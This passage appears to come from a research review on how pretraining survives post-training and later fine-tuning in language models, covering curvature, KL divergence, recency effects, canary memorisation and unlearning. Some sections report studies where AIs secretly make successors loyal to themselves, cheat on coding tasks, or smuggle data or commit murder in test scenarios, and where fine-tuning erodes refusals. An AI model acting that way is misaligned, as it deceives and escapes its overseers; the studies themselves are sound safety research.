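(2dγ² − σ) × σ

Here d is the number of inputs and γ is the size of the noise. Learning a pattern removes some error but also adds a way for the noise to cause error. Once the remaining patterns are weaker than 2dγ², learning each one adds more error than it removes. Extra pretraining here makes the model more fragile, whereas in the linear theory of the previous section the amount of pretraining made no difference to forgetting.

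### Capacity, learning rate and self-generated replay

*Forgetting in Language Models*, by Marek and colleagues, attributes a similar result to limited capacity. A language model can store roughly 2 to 4 bits per weight, so a model with 6 million weights can store about 1.5 to 3 megabytes. Marek and colleagues pretrained models of this size on English and then fine-tuned them on Spanish, with a penalty for changing their predictions on English. A model pretrained on 20 tokens per weight got better at Spanish without getting worse at English, but one pretrained on 17,000 tokens per weight could get better at Spanish only by getting somewhat worse at English.

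A model can supply its own replay data. In one experiment, a small network learned four tasks in turn, including addition and sorting digits. Before each new task, the researchers froze a copy of the network and had it generate examples of the earlier tasks. Training on these examples prevented any forgetting, whereas the network forgot the earlier tasks completely without them.

The method also worked on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a post-trained assistant with about a billion weights. Given only the marker that opens a document, it generated text that resembled pretraining data, such as the title of a medical trial or the first lines of a Python program. Its ability to produce such text is a sign that pretraining survives post-training. Marek and colleagues then fine-tuned it on Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, while penalising changes to its predictions on the generated text.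 The penalty almost eliminated the drop in its scores on science and general-knowledge tests. Most of their other experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights.

The learning rate affects both parts of the curvature estimate. According to Mirzadeh and colleagues, a high rate can lead training to a flatter minimum, but it also moves the weights further when the task changes. Marek and colleagues found the least forgetting with a high learning rate in pretraining and a low one in fine-tuning. The low rate makes fine-tuning slower, and below a certain point, halving it doubles the number of steps without further reducing forgetting. *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* proposes a compromise that keeps the rate low while the loss on the new data is high and raises it as that loss falls.

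Some experiments suggest that a low learning rate can also prevent a model from learning the new task. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) cut the learning rate of supervised fine-tuning to a tenth. The models forgot less but did not perform as well on the new task, even with ten passes through the data instead of two. However, by Marek and colleagues' rule, five times as many steps at a tenth of the rate is only half as much training, so longer runs might have reached the same performance.

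### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

Supervised fine-tuning usually trains a model on answers from another source, whereas on-policy reinforcement learning trains it on answers it generates during training. Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on models with 1 billion to 8 billion weights. The table gives their results for Llama 3.1 8B in percentage points. "Gain" is the improvement on the new task, and "drop" is the average loss on other tasks, so a negative drop is an improvement.

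| New task | Supervised: gain | Supervised: drop | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | −0.2 |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | −0.5 |

This difference in where the answers come from seems to be the main cause. Chen and colleagues found that supervised training on answers the model generated at the start of each pass also caused little forgetting. Using answers generated only once, before training began, did not prevent forgetting.

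Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, explain this by how far the model's outputs move. They measure the distance with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. Suppose a model answers a question with A 60% of the time, B 20% of the time and C 20% of the time, and both A and B are correct. Reinforcement learning that rewards any correct answer removes C and keeps the ratio of A to B, so the model answers A 75% of the time and B 25% of the time, a divergence of 0.22 from the starting model. Supervised training on examples that always answer B also makes the model fully correct, but with a divergence of 1.61. Shenfeld and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards reaches the fully correct solution with the smallest divergence from the starting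 model.

Further experiments tested whether divergence predicts forgetting. A small network learned to recognise clothing and to tell odd digits from even ones, then was trained further on the digits alone. The divergence from the starting network, measured on the digits, explained 96% of the variation in how much it forgot about clothing. Measures of how far the weights had moved explained only 34% to 58%. In language models with 3 billion weights, divergence explained 71% of the variation in forgetting. Supervised training on labels chosen to minimise divergence caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning.

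This is evidence against the idea that distance in the weights alone determines forgetting. The curvature estimate suggests why. For small moves, the divergence on a set of inputs is about ½ΔᵀFΔ, where F is the full table of Fisher information for those inputs, so moves that barely affect the outputs add little to the estimate. But weighting each move by the Fisher information of the old task still explained only 58% of the forgetting in the small network, possibly because the weights had moved too far for the approximation to hold.

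Divergence on the new task does not reliably predict forgetting either. Chen and colleagues found that the link did not always hold in their experiments. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) reports that more divergence went with more forgetting on one dataset but often with less on another, though there were only six runs for each combination of model and dataset. *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that keeping divergence low on the old task's inputs limits forgetting. Low divergence on the new task's inputs gives the same protection only if the two sets of inputs are similar enough.

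How much a model forgets also depends on the training target. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) treats a language model as a mixture of old and new behaviour. In this theory, supervised training on new examples alone drives the share of old behaviour to zero, while reinforcement learning barely changes it if the two behaviours are distinct enough. But as *Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) points out, the reinforcement-learning target already includes the old behaviour, so the two cases differ in their targets as well as their training methods.

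### A third stage of similar size

Small changes to the weights can explain why pretraining survives post-training. The weights stay near the pretrained minimum, and the pretraining loss hardly rises if curvature along their path is low enough. Reinforcement learning, now a large part of post-training, also tends to keep the outputs close to those of the starting model.

Later fine-tuning is harder to explain. Let d₂ be the change that post-training made to the weights and d₃ the change that later fine-tuning makes. If the weights were near a minimum of the post-training loss before fine-tuning, then:

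rise in post-training loss ≈ ½ d₃ᵀH_post d₃

rise in pretraining loss ≈ ½ d₃ᵀH_pre d₃ + d₂ᵀH_pre d₃

Each loss has its own Hessian. The extra term in the second line appears because post-training has already moved the weights away from the pretrained minimum.

Suppose both losses have a curvature of 1 in every direction, and d₂ and d₃ both have length 1. If d₃ is at right angles to d₂, both losses rise by 0.5. If d₃ exactly reverses d₂, the post-training loss rises by 0.5 and the pretraining loss falls by 0.5, which is reversion. If d₃ continues in the direction of d₂, the post-training loss rises by 0.5 and the pretraining loss rises by 1.5. So a third stage of similar size removes post-training first only if it moves the weights back towards pretraining or if the post-training loss is more sharply curved than the pretraining loss along its path.

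A short post-training move, d₂, takes less fine-tuning to undo than a long one, but the fine-tuning has to go in the right direction, and a random move would be almost exactly perpendicular to d₂.

In *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026) start from evidence that fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals of dangerous requests, and that removing a particular 3% of the weights destroys these refusals while leaving other abilities intact. They infer that the refusals depend on a few sharply curved directions. Even if fine-tuning starts at right angles to these directions, the curvature of its own loss can bend its path towards them. Under their assumptions, the distance moved along these directions early on grows at least as fast as the square of training time, and the damage at least as fast as its fourth power, so doubling the training could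 do 16 times as much damage.

In tests on two models with about 2 billion and 3 billion weights, curvature for safe answers was concentrated in a few directions. When all the weights were fine-tuned, the overlap between the update and these directions separated most of the harmful datasets from the harmless ones, but it did not when only a small set of added weights was trained.

The loss of most neural networks is sharply curved in a few directions and nearly flat in the rest, so these results don't show that post-training is more fragile than pretraining. Pretrained abilities might be just as fragile, and the work on overtraining suggests that they become more fragile as pretraining gets longer. A direct test would measure the curvature of both the pretraining and post-training losses along the same fine-tuning update, as Watts and colleagues did for the pretraining loss alone.

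## Recency: where the latest training wins

The expectation that post-training should outlast pretraining comes from a four-step argument:

1. Training on new data without the old degrades the old.
2. So the most recent training should dominate a model's behaviour.
3. Post-training is more recent than pretraining.
4. So post-training should be the more durable.

Recent training dominates only where the new data overlap with the old. In a linear model, training on new inputs doesn't change the output for an input orthogonal to all of them. A language model post-trained on English conversations will answer English questions the way post-training taught it, but it may still continue a page of Icelandic verse almost entirely as it learned to in pretraining.

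Even complete overlap in the data doesn't imply that the effects of post-training will last. The latest training can shape the assistant's behaviour and still be the first to degrade. Once somebody fine-tunes the assistant on new data, post-training becomes earlier training too, and the argument's premise that new training erodes earlier training predicts that its effects will degrade.

A weaker but more plausible version of the argument is that post-training should keep a larger share of its original strength than pretraining after later fine-tuning, because it has had only one stage on top of it and pretraining has had two. But post-training could still be weaker than pretraining if it started out much weaker. For example, if each stage halves the strength of everything before it, and pretraining starts at 8 and post-training at 1, then after fine-tuning pretraining is at 2 and post-training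 is at 0.5.

This version also assumes that everything fades at the same rate. *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026) gives one reason to doubt that. It reports that when an assistant with 7 billion weights trained further on chemistry text, the post-training examples it forgot least were those already familiar to it after pretraining, even though all the examples came from the same stage.

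### Text seen early and text seen late

Language models can show recency effects, in which what they learned last influences them more or is better retained. In *HUBBLE*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) pretrained six one-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. They inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data, repeating some up to 256 times. The models differed only in when these insertions occurred.

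Models that met the inserted texts only in the first quarter of pretraining had not memorised them by the end, while those that met them only in the last quarter memorised more than those that met them throughout. In unfinished models, memorisation rose while the insertions continued, peaked when they stopped and then decayed, even for texts inserted 256 times. Wei and colleagues therefore advise developers to put sensitive text early in training. They describe their tests as lower bounds, so the models may have memorised more than the tests detected.

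The decay can be fast. In an earlier study, Jagielski, Thakkar and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Forgetting of Memorized Training Examples*, planted made-up secrets called canaries in the training data and measured how easily an attacker could guess them afterwards:

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank the model gives the true one)

Each extra point of exposure halves the number of guesses an attacker needs to find a secret, and a secret the model was never trained on scores about 1. After a speech-recognition model had trained for 50,000 steps on data that included canaries, which are secrets planted to test memorization, their exposure was 14.0. After 10,000 more steps without them, it was 5.6, so an attacker would need about 330 times as many guesses. After another 40,000 steps, it was roughly 2. A language model with 110 million weights was trained on its canaries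 in a single batch. Their exposure reached only 2 and returned to chance within 10,000 steps.

How quickly models forgot an example depended on more than its recency. They took longer to forget canaries that were repeated more often, and image classifiers took longer to forget difficult examples than easy ones.

"Forgotten" here means that an outsider can no longer detect the example, which is a weaker claim than that it left no trace. Jagielski and colleagues also tested an attacker who knew the exact order of the training data and could rerun the training. That attacker could still tell with 97% accuracy whether a small image classifier had trained on a given example after 95 passes through the data.

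### How the learning rate can reverse the effect

Developers usually lower the learning rate as training goes on, so a model takes its smallest learning steps on the last examples it sees. In *Unmasking the Secret Code*, Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model with 20 billion weights to classify banking queries. They added 64 canaries, each linking an invented customer to a four-digit code, and showed the model each one eight times. The table gives the median exposure at the end of training, out of a possible 13.29.

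| When the canaries appeared | Constant learning rate | Decaying learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| First fifth of training | 3.68 | 8.76 |
| Middle fifth | 8.74 | 8.16 |
| Last fifth | 13.29 | 1.32 |

With a constant learning rate, the model retains late codes best, and the typical late code ranks first among all 10,000 possibilities. With a decaying rate, the model retains early codes better, and late codes rank barely above chance, presumably because the final steps were too small to teach them.

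A test of the finished model therefore mixes two effects. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) separated them in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They reran the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining for the billion-weight OLMo 2 model, with thousands of new documents swapped in. They compared the result with the Allen Institute's own run, which used the same data in the same order apart from the swaps. They also matched each inserted document with a similar one that they left out, and counted only the difference between the two.

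Inserting a document in the first 4,000 of about 24,000 updates initially raised the probability of a typical token in it by about 8.8%. Inserting one after update 20,000 raised it by only about 2.2%. By the end of training, the early documents had kept 21% of their gain and the late ones 82%, leaving both with a gain of roughly 1.8%. The model had lost most of what it learned early, but a test of only the finished model would miss this because the remaining gains were about equal. The larger initial gain and the greater forgetting cancelled out only because of this particular learning-rate schedule.

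With other learning-rate schedules, models best remember data from somewhere in the middle of training. Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested finished models on their own training batches, in the order the models had seen them. One model, whose learning rate dropped to a hundredth of its peak after 70% of training, did best on batches from shortly before the drop. When they retrained the model with a block of code data placed at different points, the code also helped most when placed there.

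The number of training steps since a memory formed is thus a poor measure of its age. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) proposes a better one, the sum of the learning rates of all later steps. Its models learned to answer search queries with the right web address. In one training run, an address stayed among a model's top ten answers until that sum reached about 0.29, and was gone above about 0.56. Addresses followed by 5,900 steps at a low learning rate survived as well as those learned near the end of training. When the researchers held later training equal, learning four times as many addresses caused no extra forgetting, so later updates caused the forgetting, not a lack of capacity.

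If the same measure applies to chatbots, post-training may add very little to pretraining's age, because it uses a low learning rate and a modest number of steps. Banaei and colleagues put both of their models through the full official post-training, including reinforcement learning, and 89% of the average gain from a document seen once remained. Which documents showed the gain changed a good deal, however, with a correlation of only 0.32 between before and after. Although pretraining happens first, the end of it may be hardly any older than post-training when age is measured by the training that could have overwritten it. This makes even the weaker argument from recency much less convincing.

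### Repeated memorization

The best evidence for the argument comes from experiments in which a model memorises one thing after another. In *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs*, Speicher, Khan and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia-1B, a model with a billion weights, on up to 32 strings of random letters, each 1,024 letters long. They trained it on each string 50 times before moving to the next, and never returned to the earlier ones.

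The model forgot the old strings, as McCloskey and Cohen's network forgot its addition facts. It forgot strings from later in the sequence more slowly, and it also learned new strings faster. The first string took 29 passes to reach 99% accuracy, while a new string took only 8 passes after the model had learned 15 others.

In this experiment, what the model learned later was more durable, and the amount of training that followed doesn't explain the difference. Speicher and colleagues don't know why it happened. One possibility is that the early strings taught the model something general about memorising random letters, so that each new string required smaller changes and did less damage to the previous one. If so, the benefit should depend on the tasks being alike. The strings were all of one kind and got the same amount of practice, whereas pretraining and post-training differ enormously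 in both the kind and amount of training, so it would be rash to assume the result applies to them.

### A record of training order

Models also retain some information about when they learned things. In *Fresh in Memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a one-billion-parameter Llama model on six sets of facts, one after another. The facts were about real historical figures, but used invented names such as "prickly cyan mouse" so that the model could not recognize them from pretraining. The researchers then asked the model about each name and recorded its internal activations.

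When they averaged the activations for each set, the six averages fell along a single direction in the order of training. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read the activations, to tell names in the first set from names in the last. The probes were more than 90% accurate on names they had not been trained on, compared with 50% for guessing. Neighbouring sets were harder to tell apart. A model trained on two sets could also be trained to state which set a name came from, with 79.8% accuracy on names not used in that training.

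The direction seems to track more than recency. Training again on an old set moved that set to the "most recent" end, as one would expect, but training on a set for 15 passes instead of five also moved it toward that end. After the model trained for 30 more passes on all six sets mixed together, which made them equally recent, probes could still distinguish the first set from the last with about 63% accuracy. Differences in the size of the activations or in the model's confidence explained little of this. The experiments used models of up to 8 billion weights and rather artificial facts.

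These findings do not show that a model prefers what it learned last. Krasheninnikov and colleagues showed that a model has information about what it learned last and can be trained to use it, but they do not claim that models use it in ordinary answers. Knowing which of two facts is newer is also a separate ability from giving the newer one. *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer* (2026) examines questions such as who runs a company now. Models often name a former chief executive even though they can produce the current one. Putting a date in front of the question recovered the newer fact in 61% to 81% of such cases. However, these facts were newer in the world and did not necessarily appear later in training.

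### Two regularities that favour old memories

In people, too, recent memories are usually stronger, but psychologists have long known that older ones can last better. In 1897 Adolf Jost, who studied how people learn lists of nonsense syllables, proposed that if two associations are equally strong, the older one will fade more slowly.

Suppose a memory's strength is inversely proportional to its age, and that a ten-day-old memory and a one-day-old memory are equally strong today. In ten days, the older one will be twice its present age and half as strong, while the younger one will be eleven times its present age and an eleventh as strong. If memories instead lost a fixed percentage of their strength every day, the two would remain equally strong, so Jost's law requires forgetting to slow down with age.

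The law applies only to memories that are equally strong now, which means the older one must have started out stronger. It doesn't imply that old memories are generally stronger than new ones.

Banaei and colleagues' results followed a curve of roughly this shape. On average, their documents kept 68% of their initial gain after 1,000 to 2,000 updates, 39% after 4,000 to 6,000 and 19% after 12,000 to 16,000. Forgetting therefore slowed from about 15% of the remaining gain per thousand updates to about 8%. But the learning rate was falling throughout, which would have slowed forgetting anyway.

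The other regularity is that when disease destroys memory, it tends to take recent memories first and old ones last, as the French psychologist Théodule Ribot observed in 1881. Researchers now call this pattern Ribot's gradient when it appears in amnesia after brain damage. Some patients, however, lose old and recent memories about equally, and people with semantic dementia, who gradually lose the meanings of words, often remember recent events better than distant ones. A memory's age is also hard to separate from practice, because people have usually retold their surviving childhood stories many times.

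Ribot's gradient explains very little about why an assistant might lose its post-training and keep its pretraining, although the two patterns look alike. Many neuroscientists attribute the gradient to consolidation, in which the brain goes on stabilising a memory long after the event, perhaps by replaying it as McClelland and colleagues proposed. A language model's weights don't change between gradient steps, so a fact doesn't become more stable just because the model learned it long ago. Ribot's patients had also suffered damage, while fine-tuning teaches a model something new. The retold childhood story is perhaps a closer parallel, since a common fact may appear thousands of times in pretraining.

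## Pretraining persistence: three claims and their evidence

Researchers who write that pretraining persists may mean any of three things. Survival means pretrained knowledge or behaviour outlasts post-training. Unequal loss means later fine-tuning damages post-trained behaviour more than pretrained behaviour. Reversion means later fine-tuning moves a model back towards its pretrained behaviour without replaying pretraining data. Each claim needs a different test and challenges a different step of the argument from recency.

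| Claim | Test it needs | Step it challenges |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | Compare a model before and after post-training | Step 1, that new training degrades the old |
| Unequal loss | Compare something learned in pretraining with something similar learned in post-training, before and after later fine-tuning | Step 4, that post-training should be the more durable |
| Reversion | Check whether later fine-tuning brings the assistant closer to the pretrained model | Step 2, that the most recent training dominates |

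Evidence for one claim may not settle the others. Suppose a law firm fine-tunes an assistant on short legal answers, and the assistant can still answer history questions but is now curt with everyone. It kept its pretrained knowledge but lost the manners it learned in post-training, so the loss was unequal. But a pretrained model isn't particularly curt, so the assistant did not revert to pretrained behavior.

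### What models still know after post-training

Average test scores can hide forgetting, because a model that loses one fact and gains another scores the same as before. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) therefore compares answers to the same questions before and after training, and counts a question as forgotten if the model got it right before and wrong afterwards.

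They also corrected for lucky guesses. On a question with four options, a guessing model should be right once for every three times it is wrong, so a model with 20% wrong answers probably got another 6.7% right by luck. Some of those will turn into errors later without any loss of knowledge. With k options, the expected share is:

forgetting due to chance = (1 − accuracy before) × (1 − accuracy after) / (k − 1)

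Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% because 15% of answers go from right to wrong and 5% go from wrong to right. Chance accounts for about 2 percentage points of each, which leaves 13% forgotten and 3% gained. The ordinary score would show only a drop of 10 points.

Harmon and colleagues applied this to almost 30 combinations of model and training method, using 12 benchmarks with close to 100 subdomains. Instruction tuning, which teaches a pretrained model to follow requests, caused low to moderate forgetting, which was highest on questions about culture and general knowledge. Training pretrained models to reason at length caused similar forgetting but larger gains, especially in mathematics and logic. Larger models generally forgot less. Narrow training produced the worst results. For example, a set of models trained to reason about code forgot a lot and gained little.

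These results support the claim that pretrained knowledge survives, and the true losses may be smaller than measured. Some of the code models wrote their answers inside Python programs, where the scoring software had trouble finding them, and others replied with a number when the test required a letter. Harmon and colleagues note that an item may count as forgotten because the model failed to produce knowledge it still had. They also sampled answers with some randomness, so a question the model only sometimes gets right could look forgotten even if the model's knowledge had not changed.

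However, survival in released models is weaker evidence against step 1 than it looks, because step 1 concerns training without the old data. Companies seldom publish everything they use in post-training, and if they mixed in text like the pretraining data, it would have worked as replay.

### Competence and default behaviour

A model can keep an ability but stop using it by default. *CapTrack* (Thede, Winzeck and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes competence (what a model can do when prompted well), default behaviour (such as reply length and when it refuses), and the reliable handling of instructions, formats and tools.

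The study fine-tuned seven finished assistants on legal or medical data, so it tests fine-tuning that comes after a model has become an assistant. The models came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had 4 billion to 80 billion weights. The table gives average changes after supervised fine-tuning on legal data, as percentages of each assistant's original score.

| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
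|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge and skills | −4.3 | −11.3 | little change |
| Following instructions | −13.5 | −2.9 | −2.1 |
| Coverage of relevant points | −14.1 | −18.5 | −0.9 |
| Length of replies | −35.8 | −39.3 | −3.4 |
| Use of lists, tables and other formatting | −41.3 | −46.5 | −6.9 |

An assistant's knowledge comes mostly from pretraining, while its habits of length and layout come largely from post-training. The table doesn't establish that fine-tuning erased more of the habits than the knowledge, because a 39% cut in length and an 11% fall in accuracy aren't on a common scale. Interference alone could also produce this pattern, even if a habit and a fact were equally easy to overwrite, because the habits were far more exposed to the new data. Every fine-tuning example demonstrates some length and layout, whatever its subject, but very few examples bear on any particular fact.

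Some pretrained skills also got worse. Llama's performance across languages fell by up to 29.4%, more than its instruction following did. Some of the lost defaults also gave way to behavior less like a pretrained model's. Gemma's tendency to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9% as it began refusing them, which a pretrained model rarely does.

Direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour the better of two replies, caused much less forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, with an average loss of 2.7% rather than 12.7% under matched conditions. When applied after supervised fine-tuning, it reduced Llama's loss in instruction following from 13.5% to 1.7%. Thede and colleagues treat this as partial recovery of lost abilities, and the result fits other experiments in which a few examples restored what a model seemed to have forgotten.

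### Values learned in pretraining

Developers rarely use post-training to change what a model knows about history, so it is not very surprising that this knowledge survives. They do use post-training to shape a model's values, so values are a harder test of whether the effects of pretraining persist.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, pretrained models with 6.9 billion weights on about 550 billion tokens, varying only the text about AI. They kept this text in one model's training data and filtered most of it out of another's. Other models got ordinary web text plus synthetic documents, such as news articles and film summaries, in which AIs facing serious choices behave either well or badly. For models that saw these documents throughout pretraining, they made up about 1% of the data.

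The researchers then post-trained every model in the same way, using about two million example conversations followed by preference optimisation. They tested the models on scenarios with two possible actions. In one, an AI designing its successor can make the successor faithful to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the AI's own goals. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. "Midtraining" here means the last 50 billion tokens of pretraining, which contained more carefully selected data.

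| Text about AI | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 28% |
| Good AIs added throughout | 9% | 9% |
| Bad AIs added throughout | 51% | 21% |
| Bad AIs added in midtraining only | 67% | 42% |
| Bad AIs added in a further billion tokens at the end | 74% | 43% |

The second set of results used a prompt asking the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, so the two columns aren't strictly comparable. But every model got that prompt after post-training, so the gap between 9% and 34% is clear evidence that the effects of pretraining survived.

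Post-training may not have put much pressure on these values, however. As Tice and colleagues point out, its safety examples mostly taught the models to handle harmful requests, whereas the test concerned deception and power-seeking by the AI itself. With a plainer prompt ("You are an AI assistant"), the model trained on ordinary web text still chose the misaligned action 41% of the time after post-training, barely less than before it. In the linear theory, training on inputs that don't overlap with the old ones doesn't change the old answers. Post-training that directly targeted power-seeking would better test whether pretrained values persist when post-training opposes them.

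The results for the model trained on documents about bad AIs throughout pretraining are hard to explain simply. It began with a higher rate of misaligned choices than either baseline and ended with a lower one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. But the models trained on such documents late ended with the highest rate of all, despite seeing only about a tenth as many synthetic tokens, so if exposure helps, its timing must matter too.

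Late documents about good AIs also had a large effect that partly wore off. Adding them at the end of pretraining cut the rate of misaligned choices to 0.9%, but the rate rose to 15.2% after post-training when the model got no special prompt. When the documents were spread throughout pretraining, the rate was 9.2% before post-training and 13.2% after. Banaei and colleagues might have found a similar pattern if their learning rate had not been falling, because more recent text would then have had a larger effect at first.

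Tice and colleagues trained each model only once because pretraining is so expensive, and some of the smaller differences could therefore be due to chance. Post-training also removed most of the differences between the models on tests of narcissism and similar traits. The differences that remained were fairly specific to the situations in the synthetic documents.

A larger test gave less encouraging results. In March 2026, OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* described an experiment on a pretrained model about the size of o4-mini, one of the company's reasoning models. One version trained on 230,000 of the same group's documents about good AIs, another trained on the same number about bad AIs, and a third skipped this stage. All three then went through supervised training and reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and reasoning questions, with no safety training.

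Some of the effect lasted through this reasoning post-training. On the multiple-choice scenarios, the version trained on documents about good AIs still did best and the one trained on documents about bad AIs did worst, though the differences were smaller than Tice and colleagues found. The differences were even smaller on questions from a textbook, which were less like the training documents.

In the other tests, the effect of the documents' moral slant largely disappeared. In chat tests, the two versions with extra documents usually scored about the same, and both did at least as well as the version without any. The documents about bad AIs gave the better result on one test, and those about good AIs on another. In tests where the model acted as an agent, such as coding tasks it could pass by cheating, the three versions' average scores did not differ significantly.

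OpenAI says the effects tend to disappear after reasoning post-training, which seems a little too strong given the remaining gap on multiple-choice questions. It is also unclear how much of the result elsewhere was due to forgetting, since training on text about bad AIs may never have made the model behave badly in agentic tasks.

### Unequal loss under deliberate unlearning

A fair test of unequal loss compares two things of the same kind that a model learned at different stages. Chew, Lu and colleagues (2026) came close to such a test in *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?*, a study of unlearning, which tries to remove chosen knowledge from a trained model. They used two models that accept both images and text, LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct.

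Both models already recognised certain real people and landmarks from pretraining. The researchers fine-tuned them to recognise invented people and landmarks too, then tried to make them forget both groups with the same method and settings. The method, negative preference optimisation, lowers the probability of the unwanted answers and has a weaker effect as they become less likely. In both models, knowledge of the invented examples collapsed within the first pass through the data, while knowledge of the real ones faded much more slowly. The gap was smaller when the researchers averaged over eight unlearning methods, partly because some barely removed anything and others severely damaged the model.

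Chew and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason why pretrained knowledge is harder to remove. To remove fine-tuned knowledge, one can in principle restore the weights from before fine-tuning, at no cost to anything the model knew then. Removing pretrained knowledge means moving to new weights, which may damage other knowledge. Under their assumptions:

damage to other knowledge ≥ μγ²/(2K²) − ε₀γ/K

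Here γ is how far the score on the unwanted knowledge has to fall, and K is the most that score can change per unit of distance in the weights. The weights therefore have to move at least γ/K. The constant μ sets how fast other knowledge declines with the square of that distance, and ε₀ limits how much that knowledge can improve at first. If K and μ are 1, γ is 0.5 and ε₀ is 0.1, the damage to other knowledge is at least 0.075.

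Chew and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem relies on the strong assumption that other knowledge suffers this penalty whichever way the weights move. Moving them along directions where the loss is nearly flat might remove a fact with a smaller penalty. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that an unlearning method will return to the earlier weights, even though a path to them exists.

Ordinary forgetting is a side effect of learning something else, whereas unlearning trains against the target knowledge. The simplest unlearning method increases the loss that the original training reduced, so the new gradients directly oppose the old ones. The experiment therefore measured how well knowledge resists training meant to remove it. Training on a hospital's records would put much less pressure on most of a model's knowledge, but might put more on its post-trained habits.

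The two groups of facts differed in exposure as well as training stage. A famous landmark appears in pretraining in many contexts and probably many thousands of times, while an invented one appears only in a small fine-tuning set. This difference could explain why the model lost real landmarks more slowly. The researchers also trained only a small set of added weights, both to teach the invented facts and to remove knowledge, and facts taught this way may be easier to remove than those learned in full post-training.

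### Reversion in a wash-out test

To establish reversion, an experiment has to show the direction of change as well as the loss of a behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) does this with a "wash-out" test, which checks whether a behaviour survives later training on harmless, unrelated data.

The experiment used two altered versions of Qwen3-32B, a model with 32 billion weights. Other researchers had trained both to answer in light of a philosophy of impermanence, hoping to make the model less inclined to act out of self-interest. Both versions learned from example answers written by Claude, but one had first gone through midtraining on synthetic documents. The test scenarios gave the model opportunities to commit murder or smuggle out data. The original Qwen3-32B did so in about 40% to 46% of trials, and the two altered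 versions did so far less often.

De la Fuente and Conmy then fine-tuned both versions on generic questions with answers in Qwen's own style. Misbehaviour rose back towards its original level. At the worst point, the version without midtraining had lost 88% of the improvement, and the midtrained version had lost 39%. Scores on hard science questions, which the first round of training had lowered, recovered at the same time.

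de la Fuente and Conmy ran this comparison with only one random seed, so they treat the gap between 88% and 39% as strong evidence of a direction and not as a precise estimate. The midtrained version had also seen more training material on the philosophy, so its greater durability could come from the amount, the order or the kind of data. Experiments that mix post-training data into pretraining face the same question.

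The result is also hard to apply to pretraining because Qwen3-32B had already been through post-training when the researchers began. The behaviour that returned was that of an earlier assistant, so the experiment shows a model going back to its previous stage, which may or may not resemble the pretrained model.

The harmless data also made a return to the old behaviour more likely, because Qwen had written the answers and training on them taught the altered model to imitate its earlier version. This is close to the condition for reversion in the three-weight example, where the fine-tuning data overlapped with what post-training had changed and was consistent with the older weights. The return also fits the argument from recency better than one might expect, since the newest data brought the old behaviour back.

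Another experiment in the same study shows how much the order mattered. When the researchers mixed 2,956 of Qwen's own answers into the philosophy training from the start, the model misbehaved in only 4% of trials. When they added such answers afterwards, the rate was 41%, about the same as in the original model. The 41% comes from a separate run, so the difference is large but its exact size is uncertain.

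Tice and colleagues found no reversion when they fine-tuned their post-trained models on 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The rate of misaligned choices generally stayed at its post-training level, regardless of what text about AI was in the pretraining data. The multiple-choice questions had also appeared in midtraining, which should have made reversion more likely. They take this result as evidence against elasticity in their setting, although other experiments had led them to expect it.

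The experiment's design could have separated reversion from decay. A model that guesses on two-option questions gives the misaligned answer half the time, so a rise in misalignment from 34% towards the pretrained rate of 45% might only mean that the model was getting worse at the test. A model that read about good AIs late in pretraining is more informative, because its misalignment rate was below 1% after pretraining and 15% after post-training. Reversion should lower that rate, while decay towards guessing should raise it.

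The two studies differ in model size and in the behaviour they tested, but the most important difference may be the source of the fine-tuning data. Qwen's own answers carried its old style and habits of reasoning, whereas questions about Python have little to do with whether an AI seeks power. If the data source explains the results, then whether later fine-tuning causes reversion depends on the data.

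### Facts, skills and values

The asymmetry is best supported for facts. Most pretrained facts survive ordinary post-training, and they resisted unlearning better than fine-tuned facts did. But the evidence that pretrained facts survive is much stronger than the evidence that they survive better than facts learned in post-training, because none of these studies gave both kinds of fact equal practice and then compared their loss under the same ordinary fine-tuning. Rare facts may also be more easily lost than common ones, given how much post-training changed which documents left a trace in Banaei and colleagues' models.

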